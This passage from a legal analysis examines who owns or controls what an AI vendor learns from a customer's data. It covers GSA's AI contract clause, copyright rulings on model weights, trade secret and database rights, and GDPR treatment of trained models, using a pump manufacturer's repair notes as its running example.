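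Trade secrets caused less trouble. The March draft let the government request existing documentation of a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". Engineers often call weights parameters, so a nervous vendor could have read this as a step towards requesting the weights, although a request for documentation would hardly cover them. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June redraft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have a strong claim to that exemption. The exemption protects the developer's main asset, but it also means an investigator can't use the right to documentation to get the model itself.

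The redraft also dropped the March demand for a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. The Coalition wanted the clause to exclude AI features inside commercial products, but GSA expressly covered AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It did exempt tools that a contractor uses only internally.

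Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, had called for GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that parts of the final version could still keep technology companies out of the public market. Both have a stake in the rule, but even the government's power to set terms is limited, because an agency ends up with worse AI if no good vendor will accept its terms.

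### Protecting what usage reveals

How much a vendor may learn from usage records depends on the meaning of "government usage context". Older rules protect stored files, but AI systems also expose "the questions asked, the drafts abandoned, the patterns of use", as an essay in Lawfare argued before the phrase was defined. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test at a hearing in July, and GSA adopted a very similar one.

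The final definition protects a record that exists because the government used the model under the contract, if the record shows how an agency works or would let a reader reasonably work out something important, and not public, about what the agency does, how busy it is, what it puts first or how it goes about its work. The vendor has to apply this test to its records both individually and in combination.

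The part about combinations addresses the problem Brown identified, that a valuable pattern can exist across thousands of records without appearing in any one of them. Suppose a system logs only the time, the factory and the number of tokens for each request. One entry is worthless to a competitor, but a year of entries might show that requests from one factory triple about three weeks before each shutdown, which would suggest that its technicians can predict a breakdown, and how early. Under the March text, a vendor could have pointed out that GSA gave token counts as an example of harmless technical data. A government agency would have a good case under the final definition that the whole series is protected even though no single entry is.

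The vendor still makes the first judgement, and it may judge badly, because what a reader can infer from a series of numbers depends on what else they know. The definition also covers only records, and a weight in a shared model is not a record of any one customer's work. The customer therefore has to rely on the ban on training for protection against learned changes.

### The federal memorandum and the EU's model clauses

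The clause grew out of M-25-22, an April 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, another Wiley alert, describes the March draft as carrying out the memorandum's guidance. The memorandum directs agencies to permanently prohibit vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. That prohibition is narrower than GSA's March ban, which also covered improvements made without training. The memorandum leaves agencies to settle ownership in their contracts.

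The memorandum also exempts more products than GSA's final clause. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* describes the test as whether the product is widely available commercially and whether its AI is embedded in something with substantial other purposes. A word processor with a writing assistant would probably be exempt from the memorandum but covered by GSA's final clause if the assistant were a material feature and handled government data.

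The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI, revised in March 2025, are voluntary. Public bodies attach them to a main contract, using a full version for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The buyer keeps its rights in the datasets it supplies, and the supplier may use them only to perform the contract unless the two agree otherwise. But the clauses leave intellectual property in the AI system to the main contract, so a buyer that adopted them unchanged would still have to negotiate rights to a fine-tuned model. The full version puts more weight on record-keeping, documentation and audits, which would help more than ownership would in finding out why a system failed.

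### The manufacturer borrows the clause

GSA's texts are public, so any customer can copy from them. Even if the manufacturer persuaded a vendor to accept the March draft's rules on ownership, training, feedback and deletion, combined with the final definitions of Background Data and usage context, the vendor could still lawfully learn some things.

The vendor could learn how its own machines perform. Data on response times, crashes and computing load helps it fix faults and decide how much hardware to buy, and is harmless as long as the combined figures don't reveal the manufacturer's business. The vendor might also learn from ratings. GSA's March rules give the customer ownership of all feedback, but specifically forbid its use for improvement only when it includes the customer's data and confidential information. The vendor couldn't use a technician's note that the fault was in the pump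 shaft. But a bare thumbs-down contains no such information, so the vendor could argue that it may count how many each version of its model receives. The manufacturer could answer that the vendor's licence covers only work done for the manufacturer, so the question is worth settling in the contract.

By fine-tuning a model on repair notes, the vendor's engineers would also learn how many passes over such notes work best. The March draft forbids a vendor to derive any benefit from a Custom Development for anyone else. The exemption for independent work would not cover this knowledge, because it came from the manufacturer's data, but nobody can make the engineers forget it. The Coalition asked GSA to confirm that general-purpose methods belong to the contractor unless the government specifically paid for them, which seems right. The manufacturer would do better to protect its data, its adapter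 and the patterns in its records than to claim what an engineer now knows about fine-tuning.

No contract the manufacturer signs can stop the vendor from learning the same thing elsewhere. If a rival with similar pumps lets the vendor train on its failure records, the shared model may learn the same warning signs of a breakdown, and that would be lawful.

The vendor could certify deletion of everything stored separately for the manufacturer, including an adapter or a fully fine-tuned copy. The March draft also covers backups and derivatives, so the vendor would have to delete the embeddings and any copy of the model into which it had merged the adapter.

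If the vendor obeyed the training ban, a shared model contains nothing to delete. If some of the repair notes were accidentally included in a training run, deleting the files would not remove their effect on the model. A useful certificate would therefore state both that the vendor has deleted the listed files and that it never used them to train any model it still has. Under the March draft, the vendor would have to certify only the deletion. The manufacturer should ask for both statements, and for the training records that support the second.

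The company that signs may know little about either. A contractor that resells another company's model through a cloud provider doesn't run the machines that hold the data. GSA's final clause lets contractors demonstrate compliance through subcontract terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their own vetting. Each company vouches for the next, so a false statement near the end of the chain could lead every company above it to sign something untrue. A company that hosts only the adapter might have no duties under the final definition of a subcontractor, because the March definitions, read literally, treat an adapter as a Custom Development and not as Government Data. This could be the case even if the adapter has memorised some of the repair notes.

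Deletion also has to wait until nobody needs the evidence. The March draft requires vendors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but a pump that bursts after a wrong diagnosis is not a security incident. The manufacturer should export its logs before the contract ends and direct the vendor in writing to keep the adapter and the matching version of the base model until the deadline for legal claims has passed. An investigator with only the logs could read the diagnosis the technician received, but could not rerun the model to see which changes to the question would have produced a different diagnosis.

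## Does intellectual property law give anyone title to what was learned?

A contract binds only the companies that signed it. If an engineer leaves the vendor with a copy of the manufacturer's adapter and sells it to a rival, the rival hasn't broken any agreement with the manufacturer. To stop the rival, the manufacturer needs a right it can enforce without a contract. Intellectual property law has three that might apply: copyright, trade secret protection and, in Europe, a separate right in databases.

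| Right | What it protects | Who could hold it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | Original expression by a human author | Probably nobody | Everyone, if it exists |
| Copyright in the training text | The wording of the records, but not the facts in them | The customer, for notes its staff wrote | Anyone who copies the wording |
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its holder keeps secret | The customer, for its know-how; the developer, for weights it doesn't publish | Anyone who takes it improperly or breaks a duty, and others who should have known |
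| EU database right | A collection that took a substantial investment to assemble | Whoever made the investment | Anyone who takes a substantial part |

### Are weights anyone's work?

Copyright normally starts with an author, and in the United States the author has to be human. Brown cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025. Engineers choose the data, the model's design and how fast it learns, but a program calculates the weights, which are billions of numbers that none of the engineers could have predicted. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that there is no settled precedent, but consider weights less likely to qualify for copyright than source code, which courts do protect.

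The developer's claim to authorship looks weak, although a developer could argue that photographers also leave the work to a machine. US courts have accepted a photographer's choice of lens, light and moment as authorship since the nineteenth century. But a photographer makes those choices for how the picture will look, whereas an engineer who lowers the learning rate wants fewer wrong answers and has no opinion about any particular weight. US law also excludes processes and methods of operation from copyright, however much work went into them. The manufacturer's claim is weaker still, since its staff only supplied the notes.

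UK law might give someone title to what was learned. Under the country's 1988 copyright statute, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. For an adapter, that could be the vendor, which ran the training, or the manufacturer, which ordered it and provided the data. Courts have seldom tested the rule, and the government has consulted on abolishing it.

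Even where copyright exists, paying for a work doesn't necessarily mean owning it. Brown compares AI customers to companies that commission software from an independent contractor and assume they own the copyright, although they generally need a written transfer. The manufacturer should ask for a transfer of whatever rights exist in its adapter, at least to avoid a later dispute over whether any exist.

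The lack of copyright matters more for open models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used permissive open-source licences. These are essentially copyright licences. If weights have no copyright, the developer has no copyright to license, and it can enforce any restrictions only as a contract, against people who agreed to them. The manufacturer would be unwise to rely on weights having no copyright. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that some open-weight licences restrict using a model to develop a competing one, and that a few require anyone who adapts the model to share the result on the same terms. If the manufacturer had to publish its adapter, it would lose any secret in it.

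### Do the weights contain a copy?

The manufacturer normally owns the copyright in the wording of the repair notes, because its technicians wrote them as part of their jobs. If a model can reproduce the notes, the model may be an unlawful copy of them. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this point a week apart in November 2025.

In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA argued the models had memorised the lyrics and the chatbot reproduced large parts word for word in response to simple queries. The court largely agreed. Its central finding, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and that this is reproduction under copyright law. The court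 ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

EU law has an exception for text and data mining that lets companies copy works in order to analyse them by computer. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the exception didn't protect OpenAI because the court applied it to the preparation of training data but not to the training itself. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the court reasoned that the exception covers the copies that analysis requires, such as format conversions and back-ups, but not copies that end up inside the model.

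Getty Images sued Stability AI in London's High Court, alleging that it had trained its image model, Stable Diffusion, on millions of pictures from Getty's website. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that any took place in the UK. Its narrower remaining claim relied on a UK law against importing or dealing in an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", as Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. The judge accepted that an article could be intangible, like software, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

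Evidence explains much of the difference. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, a commentary from a German law firm, observes that Getty seems to have been unable to show Stable Diffusion producing clearly memorised images. GEMA could show the judges the lyrics. The legal questions also differed. The Munich court had to decide whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in any form, while the London court had to decide whether something imported into the UK was itself an infringing copy. But these differences don't explain everything, because the English judge described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns, and that description would also fit a model that reproduces lyrics.

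*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the German ruling, similarly objects that the court treated statistical relationships as if they were fixed copies. But an MP3 file also contains only numbers from which a player calculates the song, and that would be a poor defence to a claim of copying. The objection is stronger when the model reproduces the text only occasionally.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Tobitt (2025) reported in December that Getty had permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that the term doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* places the hearing in November 2026.

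The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator. It ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters inside the model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026). The court also ruled on training in the United States, but Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that only collecting societies can bring that kind of claim. The manufacturer would therefore have to sue over a model on German servers. This judgment isn't final either.

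The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for the whole bloc, but probably not soon. Its first case on generative AI was brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), took the provisional view that training involves reproduction. But he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

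### How easily does the text have to come out?

American courts haven't yet decided whether a model can be a copy. They have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract that work without much trouble. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI cases, including Stability AI, but he and Cooper call their prediction unsatisfying as policy, so it doesn't read like advocacy.

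The US Copyright Office took a compatible position in its May 2025 report on generative AI training, which doesn't bind courts. It concluded that copying a model's weights may infringe copyright if the model has memorised substantial protected expression. It also concluded that whether training is fair use depends on the purpose, the source of the works and the effect on their market.

*The Files are in the Computer*, an earlier article by Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), sets a lower bar. Under its definition, a model has memorised a text if anyone can, by any means, reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the text. On this view, a model that has memorised a text is a copy of it, even if the model never produces the text for an ordinary user.

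The two tests can disagree about the same repair note. Suppose the note is 50 tokens long and the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 at each step. The chance that it produces the whole note is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%, or one attempt in 194. An investigator with a script could still recover the note in an afternoon, which would satisfy Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, but a judge applying a functional test might well decide that the model doesn't contain the note.

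If the manufacturer won this argument, it could block the copying and perhaps collect damages, but it would not own the model. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a legal research service on material from Westlaw. That ruling doesn't make Thomson Reuters the owner of Ross's system.

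The veto is also limited to the wording of, say, a technician's notes on a failed bearing, and no competitor wants that wording. Copyright doesn't protect the warning signs of a breakdown that the notes reveal. Even under the Munich rulings, a vendor could let every competitor benefit from those signs, as long as the model didn't also retain the notes.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects the information itself, whatever its wording. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, set similar conditions. People in the trade must not generally know the information or be able to find it out easily, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US statute applies regardless of whether or how the information is stored, so a rule that exists only as a pattern in the weights isn't excluded.

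This is why removing names does so little to protect the manufacturer. Suppose a record shows that pump 4471, in the care of a technician called Meier, vibrated at 7.1 millimetres per second and ran at 84 degrees on 3 March, fourteen months after its last service, and failed on 24 March. If the vendor deletes the serial number and the technician's name, the record still contains the readings, the service interval and the 21-day delay, which are what a competitor would pay for. Brown adds that a company's categories can be as revealing as its measurements, because deciding which failures to distinguish takes years of experience. There is already a market for business records without names. Brown cites a technology company's proposed purchase of a large airline's de-identified records, which the buyer said could be useful for training AI.

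A customer that permits training gives up much of its trade secret protection. The holder of a secret can sue someone who wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses it, but a vendor that trains with permission does nothing wrong, even if the model helps a rival. Permission may also weaken the secret against everyone else. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a company loses its property right in a secret if it discloses it to people who have no duty to protect it. Many contracts do impose that duty but also let the vendor use the customer's data to improve its services. The vendor can't show the data to anyone, but it can train a model on the data and rent that model to everyone. A rival's lawyer would argue that a customer who agreed to this didn't take reasonable steps to keep its secret.

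Whether know-how stays secret after a shared model has learned it depends on what the model's outputs reveal. If any subscriber can ask which signs precede a bearing failure and get the manufacturer's rule, the rule won't stay secret for long. The manufacturer may have a claim against a vendor that trained without permission, but it will struggle to stop subscribers who learned the rule innocently. If the model only diagnoses pumps better and its outputs never include the rule, the rule may remain a secret in law, but it would lose most of its commercial value because rivals can get the right diagnosis without knowing it.

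Rivals could also try to work out the rule by feeding the model thousands of invented readings and noting when it predicts a failure. Both statutes generally allow people to discover a secret by testing a product they obtained lawfully. The vendor's contracts with those rivals may forbid such testing, but the manufacturer isn't a party to them and may be unable to enforce them.

The EU directive gives the manufacturer another argument against an unauthorised model. It lets the holder of a secret act against "infringing goods", which include goods whose functioning significantly benefits from a secret that someone obtained or used unlawfully. A shared model trained on repair notes without permission seems to fit that description. The manufacturer would have to show that the benefit was significant, and persuade a court that a model customers use over the internet counts as goods. Unlike in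 a copyright claim, it wouldn't have to show that any sentence of the notes survived in the weights.

Ownership is harder to settle when the model finds a pattern that nobody at the manufacturer had noticed. The directive gives the right to whoever lawfully controls the information. The manufacturer controls the records and the vendor controls the weights, so each has an argument, and the contract ought to decide between them. Weights that the developer keeps on its own guarded servers are valuable and secret, and trade secret law probably protects them better than copyright does. The developer loses trade secret protection when it publishes them.

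### The EU database right

The EU's Database Directive of 1996 protects collections whose contents took substantial investment to obtain, verify or present. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. The right requires neither originality nor secrecy, so it could cover plain facts that copyright doesn't. The United States has no equivalent.

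The right fits the early stages of an AI project best. A vendor extracts the manufacturer's failure database if it copies the database into a training set, or if it copies it into a search index and keeps the index after the contract ends. But if a model learns a warning sign from 200,000 records and retains none of them, its weights don't contain a substantial part of the database. The maker can object to the earlier copying but will find it hard to claim the resulting weights. The text and data mining exception also applies to this right, unless the maker has reserved its rights.

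Where the copying happens also matters. Getty brought a database claim alongside its copyright claims, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that it fell away with the claims about training, which it depended on. A manufacturer whose European database went to servers in another country could face the same difficulty.

The manufacturer may not have the database right at all. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that only investment in collecting existing data counts, not investment in creating it. Technicians who write down why a pump failed are arguably collecting facts, but the vendor could argue that the manufacturer produced the data as a by-product of running its factories. The EU's newer Data Act also excludes data generated by connected products, so the right probably doesn't cover most of the vibration readings,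 though it is more likely to cover the repair notes.

### The departing employee

Vendors can argue that their models do only what experienced workers have always done. A technician who joins a rival after ten years with the manufacturer takes a great deal of knowledge along, and the law allows most of this.

The leading English case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler managed sales for a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans, then left and set up a competing business, using what he knew about customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. Unless they have agreed otherwise, former employees may use confidential information that has become part of their own skill and knowledge, but not trade secrets, such as a secret manufacturing process. American courts make a similar distinction.

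A residuals clause extends the idea to companies. It typically lets a company that received confidential information use whatever its staff retain in their unaided memory, for any purpose. Software firms ask for such clauses because an engineer who has seen one client's plans can't forget them before starting work for the next. Careful drafters exclude anything staff memorised deliberately and specify that the clause grants no licence to patents or copyright.

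A residuals clause, as usually worded, doesn't cover training. It covers what staff retain in unaided memory, but a model isn't a member of staff and a file of weights is hardly unaided memory. Vendors can change the wording, though. The trade body that asked GSA to let contractors keep "model know-how" was in effect asking for a residuals clause without the requirement of human memory. The manufacturer should look for phrases like this and add that residuals don't include weights, embeddings or anything else a computer stores.

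The comparison with employees is most convincing for general skill. If a model learns from the manufacturer's notes how technicians abbreviate words, or that a noisy bearing often needs grease, it would be unreasonable to let the manufacturer claim that knowledge, because the first customer in each industry could then stop others from using ordinary skills.

The comparison between a model and a departing employee fails for exact text. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court held that client information does not lose trade secret protection because a former employee took it in memory instead of on paper. A vendor therefore gains nothing by arguing that its model only remembers a secret. A model may also reproduce many of the thousands of repair notes it has learned from on request, while a person who had read them could recite very few.

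The law can't separate secrets from skill by asking whether a model memorised something or generalised it. The warning sign for a breakdown is a generalisation, yet it may be the manufacturer's most valuable secret. The standard wording on a repair form is often memorised exactly and is worth nothing. A better test is whether the model could have learned the same thing from public manuals. For an adapter, an engineer can get some evidence by switching it off and comparing the diagnoses. For a shared model, someone would have to train a second version without the manufacturer's records, which is rarely affordable.

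The reasons for being generous to employees also apply poorly to vendors. Employees have to earn a living, and a court can't order them to forget their trade. A vendor can stay in business without any one customer's secrets, and it can keep them in a separate adapter from the start. The technician who changes jobs does limited damage, because he or she helps only one rival and is no longer available to the manufacturer. The vendor can copy a model in minutes and serve every pump maker at once.

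### Ownership by exposure

*The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov, May 2026) suggests that weights trained on a company's proprietary data should belong to that company, regardless of who designed the model or where the weights came from. Ownership would depend on whether the data influenced the weights, which avoids the need to separate skill from secrets.

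The idea came from a contract negotiation. In 2024, university researchers wanted to train a bargaining system on millions of real negotiations from an online marketplace. The lawyers spent months exchanging drafts. The first draft gave the company all results, models and methods. In the final agreement, the university kept the equations, model designs and untrained models, and the company got every model trained on its data. The researchers could use the trained weights to evaluate their methods and publish results, but could not deploy or distribute them. The company had thirty days to check each paper for proprietary information.

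The rule gives a sensible result for an adapter. The manufacturer owns the adapter, and the developer keeps the base model, which was not trained on the repair notes. The proposal also covers full fine-tuning of a public base model, where the base stays public and the company whose data was used owns the fine-tuned copy. Few people would object when the base was already free, but a developer with a secret base model would refuse.

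Bergemann and colleagues are too confident that nothing on the university's side of the line contains information about the data. Engineers often choose a model's design and training settings by trying several on the proprietary data and keeping the best, so even an untrained design can reflect the data, though usually only slightly. Evidence for the wider benefits is also thin, because the proposal rests on one agreement and they only conjecture that it would lead to more collaborations.

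The larger problem is that the proposal assumes the data has a single owner. If a thousand customers' records go into a shared model, each customer has exposed it to proprietary data, so the rule gives each of them exclusive control of the same weights. Any one of them could then forbid the other 999 from using the model.

Dividing ownership by the amount of data each party supplied doesn't work well either. If the manufacturer supplied 50 million tokens out of 10 trillion, its share would be 0.0005%, even if most of what the model learned about failing pumps came from its records. It is also unclear where exposure ends. A vendor could train a new model on the shared model's answers, and the manufacturer's knowledge would reach the new weights even if the training data included none of its repair notes. If influence is the test, the new model is exposed too, as is any model trained on its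 answers.

The rule is more useful before training than after it. A vendor that accepted it would have to keep the manufacturer's records out of any weights it wanted to continue owning or rent to someone else, which is another reason to use a separate adapter.

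## What does privacy law say when a vendor learns from personal data?

The record of pump 4471's failure names the technician, Meier, and other records name the customers' staff who reported faults. Privacy law gives these people rights against companies that use information about them, though it doesn't make them owners of the records. They can ask to see the information, object to some uses, and sometimes have it erased or moved to another provider. A company's duties depend on its role, and a vendor's role changes when it trains a model for its own benefit.

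### From processor to controller

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to process personal data (any information about an identifiable person). A processor handles the data for the controller and may act only on the controller's documented instructions. When the manufacturer puts its repair notes into a vendor's system, the manufacturer is the controller and the vendor is normally its processor. The vendor can remain a processor while fine-tuning an adapter if the manufacturer ordered the adapter and only the manufacturer benefits from it.

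A vendor that trains its shared model on the notes does so for its own purpose, to sell a better product to everyone. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If the manufacturer permitted the training, the vendor hasn't overstepped its instructions, but it is still a controller under the ordinary definition. Calling it a processor in the contract doesn't change this. The same vendor can be a processor when it answers a technician's question and a controller when it later trains on that question.

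A controller needs a legal basis, and most of the six in the GDPR don't suit the vendor. Meier has no contract with the vendor. His consent would be doubtful, because employees can seldom refuse an employer's request freely, and the vendor would also need consent from everyone else named in twenty years of records. It would probably rely on legitimate interest, which lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a lawful and specific interest and needs the data to pursue it, and if the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest.

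The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, applied this test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because a company doesn't need personal data if it could reach its goal with a model that involves none. A model can predict a bearing failure without knowing that Meier serviced the pump, so a vendor that left the names in would struggle to show that it needed them. The EDPB suggests replacing names with invented ones. This is sensible but may not make the notes anonymous, since anyone with the shift roster could still work out who serviced pump 4471.

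The vendor also has to consider what people could reasonably expect when they supplied the data. A technician who wrote a repair note in 2009 could hardly have expected it to train a product for rival firms, and the EDPB doesn't think a privacy notice is enough by itself to create that expectation.

### When the weights count as personal data

Ireland's privacy authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is personal data. If it is, any company that runs the model is processing information about the people in the training set. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

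According to the EDPB, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. Models designed to give out information about people in their training data can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. Other models may have "absorbed" personal data in their weights even though nobody can point to a record there. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the weights is insignificant for every person whose data went into it. The likelihood of someone getting that data from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant for each person.

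Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from a model, taking into account cost, time, available technology and any other information the user of those means has. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger protection than one that only employees can reach. An output filter that blocks names makes accidental disclosure less likely, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights.

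This standard is hard to meet. The small adapter described earlier revealed almost ten times as many personal details when testers sampled it repeatedly. Asking a model the same question 32 times costs almost nothing, so a regulator would probably count everything those attempts reveal. Revealing a single technician's phone number could be enough to bring the model under the GDPR.

A company that claims its model is anonymous has to be able to prove it. Regulators should examine how it selected and filtered the data, how it tested the model, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. The EDPB also lists the ratio of training data to weights among the things to document, which makes sense because models memorise data until they reach capacity.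 If a regulator can't confirm the claim from the documents, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. An investigator would want many of the same documents after a pump bursts, so this duty may preserve evidence that customers didn't think to request.

### What happens after unlawful training

Suppose a vendor trained a model on the notes without a legal basis and the weights still hold personal data. If the same vendor runs the model, regulators decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the model's later use. The unlawful training counts against a vendor that relies on legitimate interest to run the model. Regulators can also fine the vendor, restrict its processing or, in some cases, order it to erase the model.

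A different company that deploys the model may also be a controller, in which case it must check for itself that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully. The EDPB expects it to look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, with more detailed checks when the risk to the people concerned is higher. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to declare that their systems comply with privacy law, but the EDPB doesn't treat that declaration as conclusive. The manufacturer may therefore have to ask how the vendor obtained and used data about other firms' technicians before it licenses a model.

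If a developer trained a model unlawfully but made it anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the unlawful training doesn't make running it unlawful. Regulators can still act against the training.

That is reasonable for Meier, who loses little when a model predicts bearing failures and retains nothing about him. It doesn't help the manufacturer, because privacy law leaves the vendor free to sell what the model learned about the warning signs of a breakdown. Vendors exploit the same gap with clauses that let them anonymise data for their own purposes, like the one in Thinking Machines Lab's data processing agreement. But anonymising personal data is itself processing, so a vendor that does it for its own purposes needs a legal basis for that step.

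The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. It also doesn't address whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. That question may be the first obstacle for a vendor that wants to reuse a customer's old records.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. As of December 2026, it hasn't changed the GDPR. The EU has adopted only the part that amends the AI Act. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, approved those amendments in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments postponed deadlines and have applied since July.

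The part on data includes a new article on using personal data for AI, and governments changed their minds about it within months. In April, the Brussels news service Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reported that a draft of 21 May deleted the article. The Council's position, agreed on 21 October, restores it as Article 88bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. The institutions will then negotiate, so vendors can't rely on the article yet.

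According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Article 88bis of the Council's text would confirm that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many already do, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows it. People could object regardless of the legal basis the company chose. Training data could include sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

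The campaign group noyb reads the article very differently. In *AI*, noyb's founder Max Schrems calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would typically prevail over people's rights. Cornelißen's reading, that companies would still have to weigh their interest against those rights, seems closer to the text, because the article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes that weighing. But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council added largely repeat duties companies already have.

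White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The Council also added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data wouldn't count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind the codes. Processors would remain under the GDPR, so a vendor couldn't escape its duties to the manufacturer by replacing Meier's name with "technician 12".

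Article 88bis also wouldn't entitle a vendor to ignore its customer. A legal basis justifies the vendor's conduct towards Meier. If the vendor had promised the manufacturer not to train and did so anyway, it would still be breaking that promise and exceeding its instructions as a processor.

The proposal still faces opposition. On 19 November, a coalition of consumer groups, trade unions, researchers and companies asked legislators not to weaken data protection (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Technicians have a particular interest in the outcome because the proposal is likely to weaken employees' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study cited in Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

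### What American law lets a vendor learn

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's rules are less strict on vendors than the GDPR. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a company that processes personal information for a business is a service provider. The state's regulations allow a service provider to use that information internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business, even if the contract doesn't mention this. It may not use the information to perform services for anyone else.

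The regulations illustrate the limit with an email marketing company. The company may study how people respond to one client's emails, improve its service and offer the improved version to everyone, but it may not use that client's address list to send emails for another client. A vendor could argue that training a shared model on repair notes is like studying the responses. That argument is plausible if the model only gets better at diagnosing pumps, but much weaker if the model gives a rival the names and phone numbers of the manufacturer's customers, which is close to using one client's address list for another. The example doesn't mention AI training, so the manufacturer should put a stricter rule in its contract.

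Since 2025, California's statute has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, so a vendor can't assume that the law covers only the training files. If the vendor's training goes beyond what a service provider may do, the manufacturer also faces legal risk. Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training* warns that letting a vendor train a shared model on personal data may make the vendor a controller and turn the disclosure into a "sale" under state law, which gives people a right to opt out. In California, a sale doesn't require money, so a discount in return for training rights might count.

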